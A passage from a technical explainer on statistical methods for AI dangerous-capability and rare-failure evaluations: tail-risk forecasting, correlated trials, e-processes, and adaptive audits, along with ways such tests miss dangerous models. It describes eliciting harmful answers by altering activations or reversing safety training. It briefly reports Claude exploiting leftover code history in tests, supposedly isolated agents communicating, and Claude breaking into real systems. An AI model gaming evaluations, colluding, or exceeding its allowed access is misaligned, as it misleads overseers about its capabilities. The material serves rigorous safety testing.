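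Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some forecasts were so far off that the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

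Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence per substance, although a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. They predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

The method assumes that prompts in real use come from the same source as the test prompts and that users don't adapt to the model's replies, though a determined attacker would. It also relies on ten data points, so a different sample of prompts can change the forecast. The tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, while deployed models handle billions of requests.

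In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) removed the reliance on fixed sentences. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. With this technique, called importance sampling, they can estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Kaur's limit does not apply because the tester uses the probability of each answer as well as its score.

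The results also show that a few trials without a harmful answer are weak evidence that a model won't give one. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests on a single try, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. Wording also had a large effect. For one request to another model, Phi-4, the most effective of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

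Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 labelled samples. They reverse and exaggerate the change that safety training made to a model, measure the failure rate where failures are common, and extrapolate back to the original model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method needs access to the model's internals or its full word probabilities, which outside testers often lack. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the model's replies, but their probabilities apply to artificially constructed prompts rather than real use.

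It is harder to apply these methods to capabilities. Testers can undo a model's training to refuse, but they have no similar way to amplify a skill that the model barely has. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) offers a more suitable method, which estimates how success rates vary across a set of tasks and uses this to predict how many tasks a model will solve if it gets many more attempts at each. The method assumes that every attempt starts afresh, so it does not apply to a model that learns from its errors. If the model fails every trial on every task, the best fit puts all the success rates at zero, and the method predicts that the model will solve no tasks, however many attempts it gets.

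None of these forecasts has a guaranteed miss rate as low as 0.1%. A tester can reasonably refuse to clear a model because of a high forecast, but a low forecast is a much weaker reason to clear it, because about a third of such forecasts turn out too low.

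## Correlated trials: when eighty failures are not eighty pieces of evidence

In the running example, 80 straight failures clear a model because a dangerous model would produce them with probability 0.0002. That figure is 0.9 multiplied by itself 80 times, which is correct only if each failure leaves the chance of the next one unchanged. Testers tend to have a handful of different tasks, not 80, and repeat each one, as AISI did with ten attempts at each of its two simulated networks.

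### How trials come to depend on each other

A model that overlooks the weak point of a network on its first attempt will often overlook it on the second, since the network hasn't changed. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* by having AI agents attempt each question in GAIA, a benchmark that requires tools and several steps of reasoning, 64 times. They then calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. It ranges from 0, where the result of one attempt at a task doesn't help predict the next, to 1, where every attempt at a task ends the same way. The figures for GAIA ran from 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest came from GPT-4o on the hardest questions, where it succeeded in 6.6% of attempts, not far from the dangerous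 rate in the running example.

Results on different tasks can also be correlated if the tasks share a template. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, has 250 school problems, each in ten languages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error of a model's average score on it was 1.9 times as large as the usual formula gives for 2,500 independent questions. The 2,500 questions therefore provide about as much evidence as 700 independent ones. A tester who changes only the machine names in a simulated network has probably made another copy of the same task.

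The order of the tasks matters only if the tester may stop early. Suppose a dangerous model succeeds half the time on the 40 easiest of 200 tasks and never on the rest, for an average of 10%. A tester who starts with the hardest tasks will clear this model at trial 80 every time. A tester who starts with the easiest may instead flag a safe model. If a safe model succeeds 10% of the time on those 40 tasks and never on the rest, it averages 2%, but it has a 34% chance of at least two successes in the first 12 trials, which is enough to raise a false alarm.

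Runs can also affect one another directly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns about leftover files, cached data and exhausted memory, and reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the history of code changes from earlier trials. METR (August 2026) found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with one another.

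Unequal task difficulty doesn't by itself make trials correlated. If the tester draws a new task at random from a large pool for each trial, a model that averages 10% over the pool has a 10% chance of success on every trial, whether it solves every task one time in ten or solves one task in ten every time. But when tasks differ in difficulty for the model, trials that share a task are correlated.

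Those two models pose different threats, though. With enough attempts, the first will get into any network in the pool, while the second will get into a tenth of them immediately and never into the others. A tester who cares about only one network can treat repeated attempts from a clean start as independent trials, but the conclusion then applies only to that network.

### The same eighty failures, calculated three ways

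If a dangerous model has an average success rate of 10% across all tasks, the probability of 80 failures depends on how the tester arranged the trials.

- **80 tasks, one attempt each.** The trials are independent, so the probability is 0.9⁸⁰ = 0.0002.
- **8 tasks, ten attempts each, with every task always or never solved.** The first attempt at a task settles the other nine, so only the choice of tasks is random. The probability is 0.9⁸ = 0.43.
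- **8 tasks, ten attempts each, with a correlation of 0.1 within tasks.** The beta-binomial model covers this case. It gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1.

For an average success rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.1, the two parameters of the beta distribution are 0.9 and 8.1. The model fails its first attempt at a task with probability 8.1/9, or 90%. Each failure makes it more likely that the task is a hard one, so the probability of another failure rises to 9.1/10, then 10.1/11, and so on up to 17.1/18 for the tenth attempt. The product of these ten fractions, 0.484, is the probability that the model fails all ten attempts at one task. The probability that it fails all eighty attempts across eight tasks is 0.484⁸, or about 0.003.

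A correlation of 0.1 between attempts at the same task makes a dangerous model about 14 times as likely to fail all eighty trials as it would be with independent trials. That probability is 0.3%, three times the cap on misses, and it excludes dangerous models that succeed once or twice and are still cleared. Wald's cap on misses assumes that a dangerous model has at least a 10% chance of success on every trial, but after nine failures at one task, its chance on the tenth attempt is only 5%.

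The table repeats the calculation for other correlations. The last column shows how many tasks a model must fail, ten times each, before the correctly calculated likelihood ratio reaches Wald's boundary for clearing the model. These counts are calculated for the case where safe models have the same correlation as dangerous ones.

| Correlation within tasks | Dangerous model fails 8 tasks × 10 attempts | Failed tasks needed to clear a model |
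|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 12 |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 29 |
| 0.77 | 24% | 48 |
| 1 | 43% | 80 |

The GAIA figures correspond to the rows from 0.3 to 0.77. A hacking test may not have the same correlation as a set of research questions, but a value near zero would be surprising.

Positive correlation makes both long runs of failures and clusters of successes more common, so both error rates rise, but not equally. If a model solves each task either every time or never, and the tester finishes all attempts at one task before starting the next, the SPRT clears the model only if it can solve none of the first eight tasks. The false-alarm rate then rises from 5.9% to 1 − 0.98⁸, or 15%. The miss rate, the more harmful error, rises more than 400-fold, from 0.1% to 43%.

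The damage is this lopsided partly because the limit on misses is so strict. A probability of 0.1% depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, where clustering has the largest effect. With looser limits, the effect is milder. *Cluster designs to assess the prevalence of acute malnutrition* simulated a sequential survey with 67 clusters of three. For one pair of thresholds, raising the correlation within clusters from 0 to as much as 0.25 increased the two error rates from 9.5% and 16% to at most 16% and 25%.

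### The design effect, and why it can't replace the likelihood

Survey statisticians summarise clustering with the design effect. With k trials per task, it equals

1 + (k − 1) × correlation.

With ten attempts per task and a correlation of 0.1, clustering increases the variance of the average success rate by a factor of 1.9. The effective sample size of 80 trials is then 80/1.9, so they estimate the average about as precisely as 42 independent trials. However many times the tester repeats a task, the effective number of attempts at it cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand attempts at one task are equivalent to fewer than two independent attempts.

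Under the beta-binomial model, a dangerous model has a 0.3% chance of failing all 80 trials. Putting the effective sample size of 42 into the formula for independent trials overstates that chance as 0.9⁴², or 1.2%. The error arises because the design effect describes only the variance, while the probability of 80 failures depends on the whole distribution of success rates across tasks. Two other dangerous models show how much that distribution matters. Both have an average success rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.1, so they have the same effective sample size.

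- One succeeds 19% of the time on about half of the tasks and never on the rest. It fails all 80 trials with probability 0.7%.
- The other always solves about 1% of the tasks and succeeds 9% of the time on the rest. It fails all 80 with probability 0.05%.

The effective-sample-size shortcut is cautious in these cases because it overstates the chance of a miss. But once there are successes, it ignores where they occurred. Suppose the model succeeds twice in 80 trials. The shortcut treats this result the same whether the successes came on one task or two. Under the beta-binomial model, the likelihood ratio is about 1/12 if both came on the same task and 1/4 if they came on different tasks, because a second success is less surprising on a task the model has already solved.

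Health surveys use design effects to set pass marks. *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys* describes one method that multiplies the variance of the total count by the design effect, and another that uses the beta-binomial distribution. The first is reasonable for totals over many clusters, but a tester with eight tasks and no successes needs the second.

### What the remedies cost

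New tasks are the best remedy where the tester can get them. Eighty tasks tried once each cost the same $800 to run as eight tasks tried ten times, at AISI's average price, and they make the original calculation valid again. Mustahsan and colleagues also favour more tasks because they improve precision. With 400 attempts, and five times as much variation between tasks as between attempts, 100 tasks tried four times give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks tried 40 times. But new tasks take work to write, far more for a simulated corporate network than for a quiz question, and a tester who saves effort by using a template will have clustered trials again.

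If new tasks aren't available, the tester can treat the task as the unit and count it as one failure only if every attempt at it failed. A dangerous model's chance of failing all ten attempts at a randomly drawn task is at most its chance of failing the first, which is 90%, so this rule keeps the cap on misses however correlated the attempts are. But clearance takes 80 failed tasks, and ten attempts at each raise the cost to $8,000. False alarms also become more common, because a safe model gets ten chances at every task and may solve up to 18% of them at least once. Counting only the first attempt avoids the extra false alarms but wastes the other nine attempts.

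If the model fails all eight tasks, this approach shows, with 95% confidence, only that it solves fewer than 31% of such tasks.

Standard errors adjusted for clustering are also unreliable in a small evaluation. When every trial fails, both the ordinary and the adjusted standard error are zero, as if the failure rate were known with certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found in simulations that neither kind gives reliable intervals when data are scarce. The usual minimum is about 50 clusters, according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% err 8% to 12% of the time.

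A tester can instead keep the SPRT and model the clustering by using beta-binomial probabilities for each task in place of the binomial ones. Plant pathologists already do this. *Sampling for Plant Disease Incidence* (Madden and Hughes, 1999) combines the SPRT with the beta-binomial distribution to test how common a disease is when infected plants occur in clusters. In the running example, a correlation of 0.1 raises the number of trials needed to clear a model that never succeeds from 80 to 120, which is a manageable increase.

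If every trial fails, the results contain no information about the correlation, so the tester has to take a value from other models or other tasks. This is risky because the correlation can differ between models. On the same GAIA questions, it was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5. A tester who used the GPT-4o figure for GPT-5 would require 19 failed tasks when more than 29 were needed. It is safer to assume a value near the top of the plausible range and run the extra tasks.

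If an AI judge scores the trials, the statistical model also has to cover the scoring. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven models to judge the same answers ten times each. On the main set of answers, ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A statistical model that treated the judgments as independent underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 settings, and adding more judgments did not fix this in simulations. The beta-binomial version did much better, but it was still badly biased in simulations where the correlation was 0.75 or higher. Repeated judgments from the same judge are therefore a poor substitute for reading the trial record.

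Randomising the order takes almost no effort and removes the problem of tasks sorted by difficulty. Pilditch makes it a condition for using AISI's optstop, but Inspect, the evaluation software that optstop works with, doesn't shuffle tasks by default. Pilditch also advises splitting mixed tasks into groups of similar difficulty. If there are only eight tasks, shuffling doesn't reduce clustering, because the same eight tasks still produce all 80 results. A tester with more tasks should try each one once before repeating any.

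Every trial should also start from a clean copy of the environment so that runs don't share files or memory, though they can still fail for the same reason. Anthropic warns that when a capable model fails a task in all of many trials, the task is usually broken. Before counting such failures as evidence of safety, the tester should check that a known solution passes.

### Huber's robust ratio test

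A few trials may go wrong in ways nobody can model, such as a scoring error or a network fault. *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (Huber, 1965) proposed limiting how much any one observation can move the likelihood ratio. The tester sets an upper and a lower limit on the factor by which each observation multiplies the ratio, and replaces any factor outside that range with the nearer limit. The limits depend on how far the true probabilities might stray from the assumed ones. *Robust Sequential Testing* (Quang, 1985) proved that the sequential version is nearly the best possible in the worst case when the hypotheses are very close together.

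When each trial can only succeed or fail, this amounts to moving the two rates toward each other. If either rate might be off by one percentage point, the tester compares 9% with 3%. A success then multiplies the odds of danger by 3 instead of 5, and clearance takes 107 straight failures instead of 80. Allowing for two points raises that to 160, and three points to 320. At four points both rates are 6%, so no test can separate them. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, give the general limit on this allowance, which is half the distance between the two hypotheses. They also construct a version of the test that caps the probability of one chosen error, even if the disturbance on each trial depends on earlier results. For a tester whose null is "dangerous", that error would be the miss.

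This protects against occasional bad trials but not against repeated attempts at one task. With a correlation of only 0.1, a dangerous model's chance of success falls by five percentage points after nine failures, more than any version of the test can allow in this example.

Huber's aim also doesn't fully suit capability testing, because he wanted to stop "a small minority of the observations" from overriding the majority, and in a capability evaluation one genuine success can outweigh many failures. He added that this minority might be a prime source of information for improving the statistical model, so a tester who uses the robust test should still check every success.

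## Tests that allow peeking and adaptive search

Testers look at early results, drop prompts that fail, try new tools and ask for more time when a result is close. Wald's test allows a look after every trial. Statisticians have since developed e-processes, which also remain valid when a tester stops for an unplanned reason or chooses the next task based on the last one.

### How repeated looks inflate the error rate

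Suppose the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous. The p-value here is the probability that a model with a 10% success rate would succeed as rarely as this one has. In a fixed design, the tester calculates it once. If the tester instead recalculates it after every trial and clears the model as soon as the p-value falls to 0.1% or below, a model can pass after 66 trials with no successes, 89 with one, and so on up to 175 with six.

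Each of these seven results has a probability below 0.1% for a dangerous model if the tester checks only at that point. But checking at all seven points gives a dangerous model seven chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing to 0.35%, three and a half times the cap. More trials would raise it further. Bibaut, Kallus and Lindon (2022), in *Near-Optimal, Near-Calibrated, Non-Parametric Sequential Tests*, point out that a standard test statistic will eventually reject a true null if the analyst keeps collecting data, however strict the cutoff. With a cap of 0.1% this would take an extremely long time, so the practical danger is an error rate several times the stated one.

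A tester who knows how many looks there will be can correct for them. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* uses Pocock's method, taken from clinical trials, which applies the same stricter cutoff at every look to keep the total error within the cap. The method assumes that results are independent and that the test statistic roughly follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when a model almost never succeeds. It also doesn't correct for an extra week of testing that somebody requests after the last planned look.

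### The e-process and Ville's inequality

An e-process is a running measure of evidence against the null. It starts at 1 and is never negative. If the null is true, the average value of the e-process when the tester stops is at most 1, whatever the stopping rule. The e-value, used earlier for costs that change after the results are in, is the one-off version. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against the null in a game that is fair if the null is true.

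In the running example, the tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets before each trial that the model will fail.

- A failure multiplies the stake by 0.98/0.90, or 1.089.
- A success multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2.

If the model succeeds exactly 10% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.089 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the model succeeds more often, the tester loses money on average. If it succeeds 2% of the time, the stake grows by an average of 7% per trial.

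The tester clears the model when the stake reaches 1,000. This takes 82 straight failures, or 101 failures if there is one success. The number 1,000 comes from Ville's inequality, which states that, under the null, an e-process ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α. The proof is short:

1. Let the tester stop when the stake first reaches 1,000, or at trial N if it hasn't by then.
2. If the null is true, one more trial never raises the average stake, so no stopping rule can raise it either. The average stake at the stopping point is at most 1.
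3. The stake is at least 1,000 in the runs that reached 1,000 and at least zero in all others. The average is therefore at least 1,000 times the probability of reaching 1,000.
4. That probability is therefore at most 1/1,000. Since this is true for every N, it is also true of a test with no time limit.

The second step is a case of Doob's optional stopping theorem. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) uses the theorem to show that a tester can keep multiplying e-values from successive trials and stop at any time. The proof doesn't depend on why the tester stops. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) states that the error cap holds regardless of when or how often anyone inspects the result.

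This makes unfinished evaluations useful. Suppose a tester's access to a model ends after 60 straight failures, when the stake is 166. A second institute can see that result, decide to continue because of it, and clear the model after 22 more failures. The 0.1% cap still holds, even though nobody planned the second evaluation. With p-values, continuing because of the first result would have invalidated the guarantee.

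### Choosing how much to bet

The multipliers of 1.089 and 0.2 are the best choice if safe models succeed 2% of the time. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for spotting AI agents that are about to fail, proves that when the alternative is true, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows faster on average than that of any other e-process. The paper calls this a sequential analogue of the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

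A tester who expects safe models never to succeed can bet the whole stake on failure on every trial. Each failure then multiplies the stake by 1.111, so 66 failures are enough, but a single success reduces the stake to zero. This test is equivalent to the strict 66-trial design from the Neyman-Pearson section.

The tester can also split the stake between the two bets, because a weighted average of e-processes is an e-process. With half on each, a model that always fails is cleared after 71 trials instead of 82. If the model succeeds once, the all-or-nothing half is lost and clearance takes 110 trials instead of 102. This seems a good trade for a tester who is unsure how often safe models succeed. The tester can also change the bet between trials, as long as each bet is set before its trial begins.

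### What replaces the i.i.d. assumption

As with the stricter version of Wald's test, the cap on misses holds as long as a dangerous model has at least a 10% chance of success on every trial, given everything that happened before it, including earlier results, the tester's choice of tasks and anything the model may have stored. Bibaut and colleagues likewise define their null hypothesis by the expected value of each observation given the earlier ones, which lets the observations depend on one another.

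Under this condition, the tester can safely follow up promising leads by switching to prompts on which a dangerous model is more likely to succeed, because its chance of success stays above 10%. Switching to tasks that the model keeps failing is unsafe because it can push that chance below 10%, and the tester is then betting on failures that were nearly certain even for a dangerous model.

An average success rate of 10% is not enough, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show the same for the upper limit in their milestone method. If a hidden factor makes all attempts in a campaign succeed or fail together, and each succeeds 10% of the time on average, then two attempts in a row both succeed 10% of the time rather than 1%.

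The same thing happens when a tester repeats a failed task. Suppose a dangerous model always solves 10% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Its first attempt at a randomly drawn task has a 10% chance of success, so the first bet is fair. If that attempt fails, every repeat will also fail and multiply the stake by 1.089 at no risk. The tester therefore has a 90% chance of reaching 1,000 on a single task and clearing the dangerous model.

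The fix is to use one e-value per task. The tester draws each new task at random and updates the stake once, after finishing all attempts at it. The tester can do this by multiplying the stake by the average of the attempts' multipliers, which are 1.089 for each failure and 0.2 for each success. If the model is dangerous, each multiplier has an expected value of at most 1 before anyone has tried the task, so their average does too, however strongly the attempts depend on one another.

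Ten failures at a task then multiply the stake by 1.089, the same as one failure. Nine failures and one success multiply it by 1, so a single lucky success no longer undoes the gain from 19 failures. Repeats reduce false alarms, but the fastest clearance still takes 82 different tasks. A tester who assumes a particular correlation between attempts can use far fewer tasks, as the beta-binomial calculations showed, but the cap on misses then depends on that assumption.

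Small task pools need another adjustment. If a dangerous model can solve 20 of 200 tasks and the tester has just drawn one of those 20, the model's chance of solving the next task is 19/199, slightly below 10%. In *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) account for this by fixing a random task order in advance and recalculating the fair bet from the tasks that remain. They use this method to decide whether a program that rewrites itself has produced a better version. The verdict can be that a named version is better, that none is, or that the budget ran out before the evidence was sufficient. In six recorded series of rewrites, the method decided every round using an average of 19% of the scores, with no wrong verdicts.

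Drawing tasks without replacement can reduce the number of trials needed. If the model either always or never solves each of the 200 tasks, 56 straight failures in random order are enough to rule out 20 or more solvable tasks at the 0.1% level. The conclusion covers only those 200 tasks.

### Two opposed nulls for an adaptive audit

People who look for flaws in AI systems often choose each test case after seeing the last result. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, study what such a search can prove. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a fixed share of all inputs and on which the system's average score is below a threshold. Their method tests two null hypotheses at once.

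- The model's null is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the auditor has found one.
- The auditor's null is that this auditor's search will have settled on a failure mode by the time it has used a budget of m observations. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

Both nulls are false when a system has a failure mode but passes the audit because the auditor is looking in the wrong place. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two nulls become exact opposites only as the budget grows without limit, and only if the auditor's strategy is consistent, meaning it eventually homes in on a failure mode whenever there is one.

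A second theorem shows that no anytime-valid test of the auditor's null has power above its error level until the auditor has spent the search budget. If the tolerated error is 5%, a system that deserves to pass has at most a 5% chance of passing before then, which is no better than passing 5% of systems at random.

The proof compares two audits that are identical up to some point before the budget runs out, when the auditor is about to find a failure mode in the first audit but will never find one in the second. The data up to that point are the same, so the test must have the same probability of passing the system by then in both audits. That probability is at most 5% in the first audit, where passing would be an error, so it is also at most 5% in the second. Zhou and colleagues therefore start the e-process for the auditor's null only once the budget has run out.

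The e-process for the model's null starts immediately. The simplest version uses a fixed likelihood ratio, as in the running example. A second version estimates the failure rate from earlier results and bets on that estimate. A third splits the stake among several starting times, because an auditor may need time to find the weak spot. The most powerful version combined the second and third.

### Results on science questions and clinical notes

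In the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 448 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They simulated which answers were right, so they knew where the failure mode was. The simulated system fell below the threshold of 85% accuracy in chemistry, by amounts that varied between settings. Each audit could check up to 250 answers, with a tolerated error of 5%.

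The adaptive auditors found the failure mode much more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan. An auditor who knew its location in advance needed only about 15 to 25 answers. Auditors with fixed plans often passed the flawed system. Zhou and colleagues call those passes mathematically correct but warn that readers could take them as evidence that the system is robust.

When the system had no failure mode, every method usually passed it, but the better auditors needed many more observations. They were better at finding groups that looked weak, so they took longer to establish that their search had found no failure. A system may therefore pass quickly because the search was poor.

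The second experiment used real errors. A language model had extracted 28 categories of information about housing, drug use, mental health and similar matters from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, and 11 categories were below the 83% threshold. The adaptive auditor saw only the text and the results so far, not the accuracy of each category, yet it sampled the weak categories more often (the correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency was −0.84). Only an auditor who already knew which categories were weak did better than the combined e-process.

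The auditors in both experiments were computer programs, so the results don't show how well human testers would search. The error guarantee covers human testers too, since it holds for any strategy.

### From weaknesses to capabilities

A search for a dangerous capability has the same structure with success and failure exchanged.

| | Search for a weakness | Search for a capability |
|---|---|---|
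| Target of the search | Inputs with low scores | Prompts and tools with a high success rate |
| Model's null | No such inputs exist | No such prompts and tools exist |
| Auditor's null | This search will reach them within its budget | This search will reach them within its budget |
| Rejecting the auditor's null | The system passes this audit | The tester clears the model |

The method for detecting a failure mode applies here with almost no changes. A tester who wants to reject "safe" uses the likelihood ratio as the stake and flags the model when the ratio reaches 10, which caps the probability of a false alarm at 10%. The tester may invent new prompts during the test, as long as a safe model would succeed on each one at most 2% of the time, given everything observed so far.

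Clearing a model is harder, because a dangerous model may succeed far less than 10% of the time before the tester finds a good prompt. The 10% condition doesn't hold during this search, so failures from it can't count toward the 82. If the tester allows 40 trials for the search, they can clear the model after 122 trials at the earliest. They also have to defend the claim that 40 trials would have been enough to reach a 10% success rate on a dangerous model. Zhou and colleagues advise larger budgets when the stakes are high.

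Showing that a search for capabilities is consistent is also much harder. In the experiments, a failure mode covered at least 5% of a known set of inputs, so even random sampling would soon have found it. Nobody has a complete list of the prompts, tools and training methods that might draw out a capability. The one that works may be a tiny fraction of what a tester could try, and an attacker needs only that one. The theorem that makes the two nulls opposites therefore helps little here.

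Passing a weak audit therefore shows little. Suppose a search finds a working method within its budget for seven in ten dangerous models and never finds one for the other three. The e-process keeps the miss rate at 0.1% for the seven, but the tester will eventually clear the other three. The overall miss rate is about 30%, so a report that gives only the 0.1% figure would be badly misleading. Testers can estimate that 30% by running the search on models known to have the capability.

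### Stopping when the estimate is precise

Much of the work on shortening AI evaluations aims for a precise estimate rather than a choice between hypotheses. Pilditch distinguishes stopping rules in the same way, and AISI's optstop uses the kind that stops when an estimate is precise enough. After each batch of results, the program calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the success rate with a stated probability (97% by default) according to a Bayesian model. In the published tests, sampling ended once the interval was less than five percentage points wide. The program applies this kind of rule both to repeated attempts at one task and to a group of tasks.

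Pilditch tested it in nine settings, combining three kinds of score with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 2,000 planned trials. All of them ran, and the program recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. Scores at the stopping points differed from the full-run scores by an average of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. The planned number of trials was generous, and Pilditch notes that an evaluation with fewer planned trials would leave less to cut.

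The feature that matters most for rare capabilities is the fivefold caution for estimated success rates below 1%. It did not affect these results because the lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5%.

Pilditch tested it separately on synthetic data, with the trigger raised from 1% to 10%. The data meant to represent a 1% success rate had an actual rate of 0.65%. Without the extra caution, the program stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times the actual rate. With the fivefold factor, it continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. Factors of 10 and 50 used most of the 2,000 trials and improved accuracy little.

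The raised trigger probably mattered, because an estimate of 2.7% is above the default trigger of 1%. At the default setting, the program might have stopped at trial 120 despite the fivefold factor. A tester worried about rare successes would be wise to raise the trigger, as Pilditch did in this check.

### Why precision is a different target from a capped miss rate

A width rule stops testing once the interval is narrow enough, wherever the interval lies. An interval from 6% to 11% is narrow enough, but it contains the dangerous rate of 10%, so the tester stops without knowing whether the model reaches that rate. The rule also wastes trials when the answer is obvious. If a model succeeds half the time, narrowing the interval to five points takes roughly 1,900 independent trials, while Wald's test would flag the model after about four.

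The width also determines the miss rate, though the tester may not notice this. Suppose a tester allows a width of ten points and clears any model whose estimated rate is below 5%. Sampling could then end after about 90 trials with 4 successes. A dangerous model would have 4 or fewer successes 5% of the time, which is fifty times the miss-rate cap in the running example.

A width rule can also be stricter than necessary. With the fivefold caution applied, a simple version of the calculation requires about 350 failures in a row, more than four times as many as Wald's test. The miss rate would be tiny, but the rule doesn't set it directly. The interval's stated probability can't replace a cap on the miss rate either. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time. These problems don't make optstop a bad tool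 for measuring how well a model performs, which is its purpose. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* lists separate rules for stopping at a given precision and for stopping when a score is clearly above or below a threshold, because they serve different purposes. A dangerous-capability evaluation usually needs the threshold rule.

Pilditch defends Bayesian stopping by arguing that conclusions drawn from a prior and the data don't depend on why sampling ended. That is correct for someone who accepts the prior, but it doesn't cap the miss rate for every dangerous model. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes that the Bayes factor, the Bayesian version of the likelihood ratio, is unaffected by the stopping rule only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses.

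Suppose that in the running example "dangerous" instead means any success rate from 10% to 100%, and the tester treats all of these rates as equally likely. Most of them are so high that a short run of failures practically rules them out, so the Bayes factor reaches 1,000 to 1 in favour of "safe" after only 39 straight failures. But a model with a 10% success rate fails 39 times in a row with probability 1.6%, sixteen times the cap. The e-process avoids this because the tester bets against the lowest dangerous rate, which is the hardest to distinguish from safe.

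### Confidence sequences

A tester who wants both an estimate and a guarantee can use a confidence sequence, which gives a range after each trial, with a stated probability that all the ranges contain the true value. An ordinary confidence interval contains the true value with its stated probability only if the sample size is fixed in advance.

To build a confidence sequence, the tester runs a separate e-process against every possible success rate and discards each rate whose e-process reaches 1/α. With the 2% bet and α at 0.1%, 82 straight failures rule out every rate of 10% or more, and 300 rule out every rate above about 4.2%. The tester can publish the range of remaining rates at any point, and a reader who considers 5% dangerous can check whether the range excludes it.

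Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied how to choose questions so that the range narrows quickly. In their setting, the tester uses earlier models' results on the same benchmark to predict which questions will be most informative about the new model. Hsu and Shekhar compared several such strategies with drawing questions uniformly at random. No strategy was best in every case, and random drawing was often competitive and sometimes better.

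One reason is that a clever strategy rarely selects some questions. When one comes up, its result needs a large weight to keep the average unbiased, so the tester has to bet cautiously throughout. Another reason is that predictions from earlier models are less useful when the new model differs from those models, as a frontier model often will. The comparison used only synthetic data.

This is consistent with the success of adaptive search in the audits by Zhou and colleagues, because Hsu and Shekhar were estimating an average over a fixed set of questions, whereas the auditors were looking for the worst part of a set. A tester can first search adaptively for prompts and tools that work, then apply the best of them to tasks drawn at random. Provided that the search found effective prompts and tools, the random draw gives the tester good reason to believe that a dangerous model would have had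 at least a 10% chance of succeeding at each new task.

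## Errors that more trials cannot remove

Every guarantee so far assumes that a dangerous model would succeed in at least 10% of trials under the tester's conditions. If the prompts are poor, or the scoring overlooks real successes, a dangerous model may appear to succeed in only 2% of trials, and no stopping rule can then distinguish it from a safe one.

Sampling error comes from chance in a limited number of trials, and it shrinks as the tester runs more. Systematic error pushes every trial the same way, so more trials do not remove it. Anthropic ran into a systematic error when it searched its records for hacking tests in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. A fourth was in transcripts that the search had left out, so rereading the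 141,000 would not have found it.

### The floor under the miss rate

Let q be the probability that something about the evaluation makes a dangerous model perform like a safe one. A dangerous model that shows its ability gets through with probability m. One that performs like a safe model gets through as often as safe models do, with probability 1 − f. Together,

overall miss rate = (1 − q) × m + q × (1 − f).

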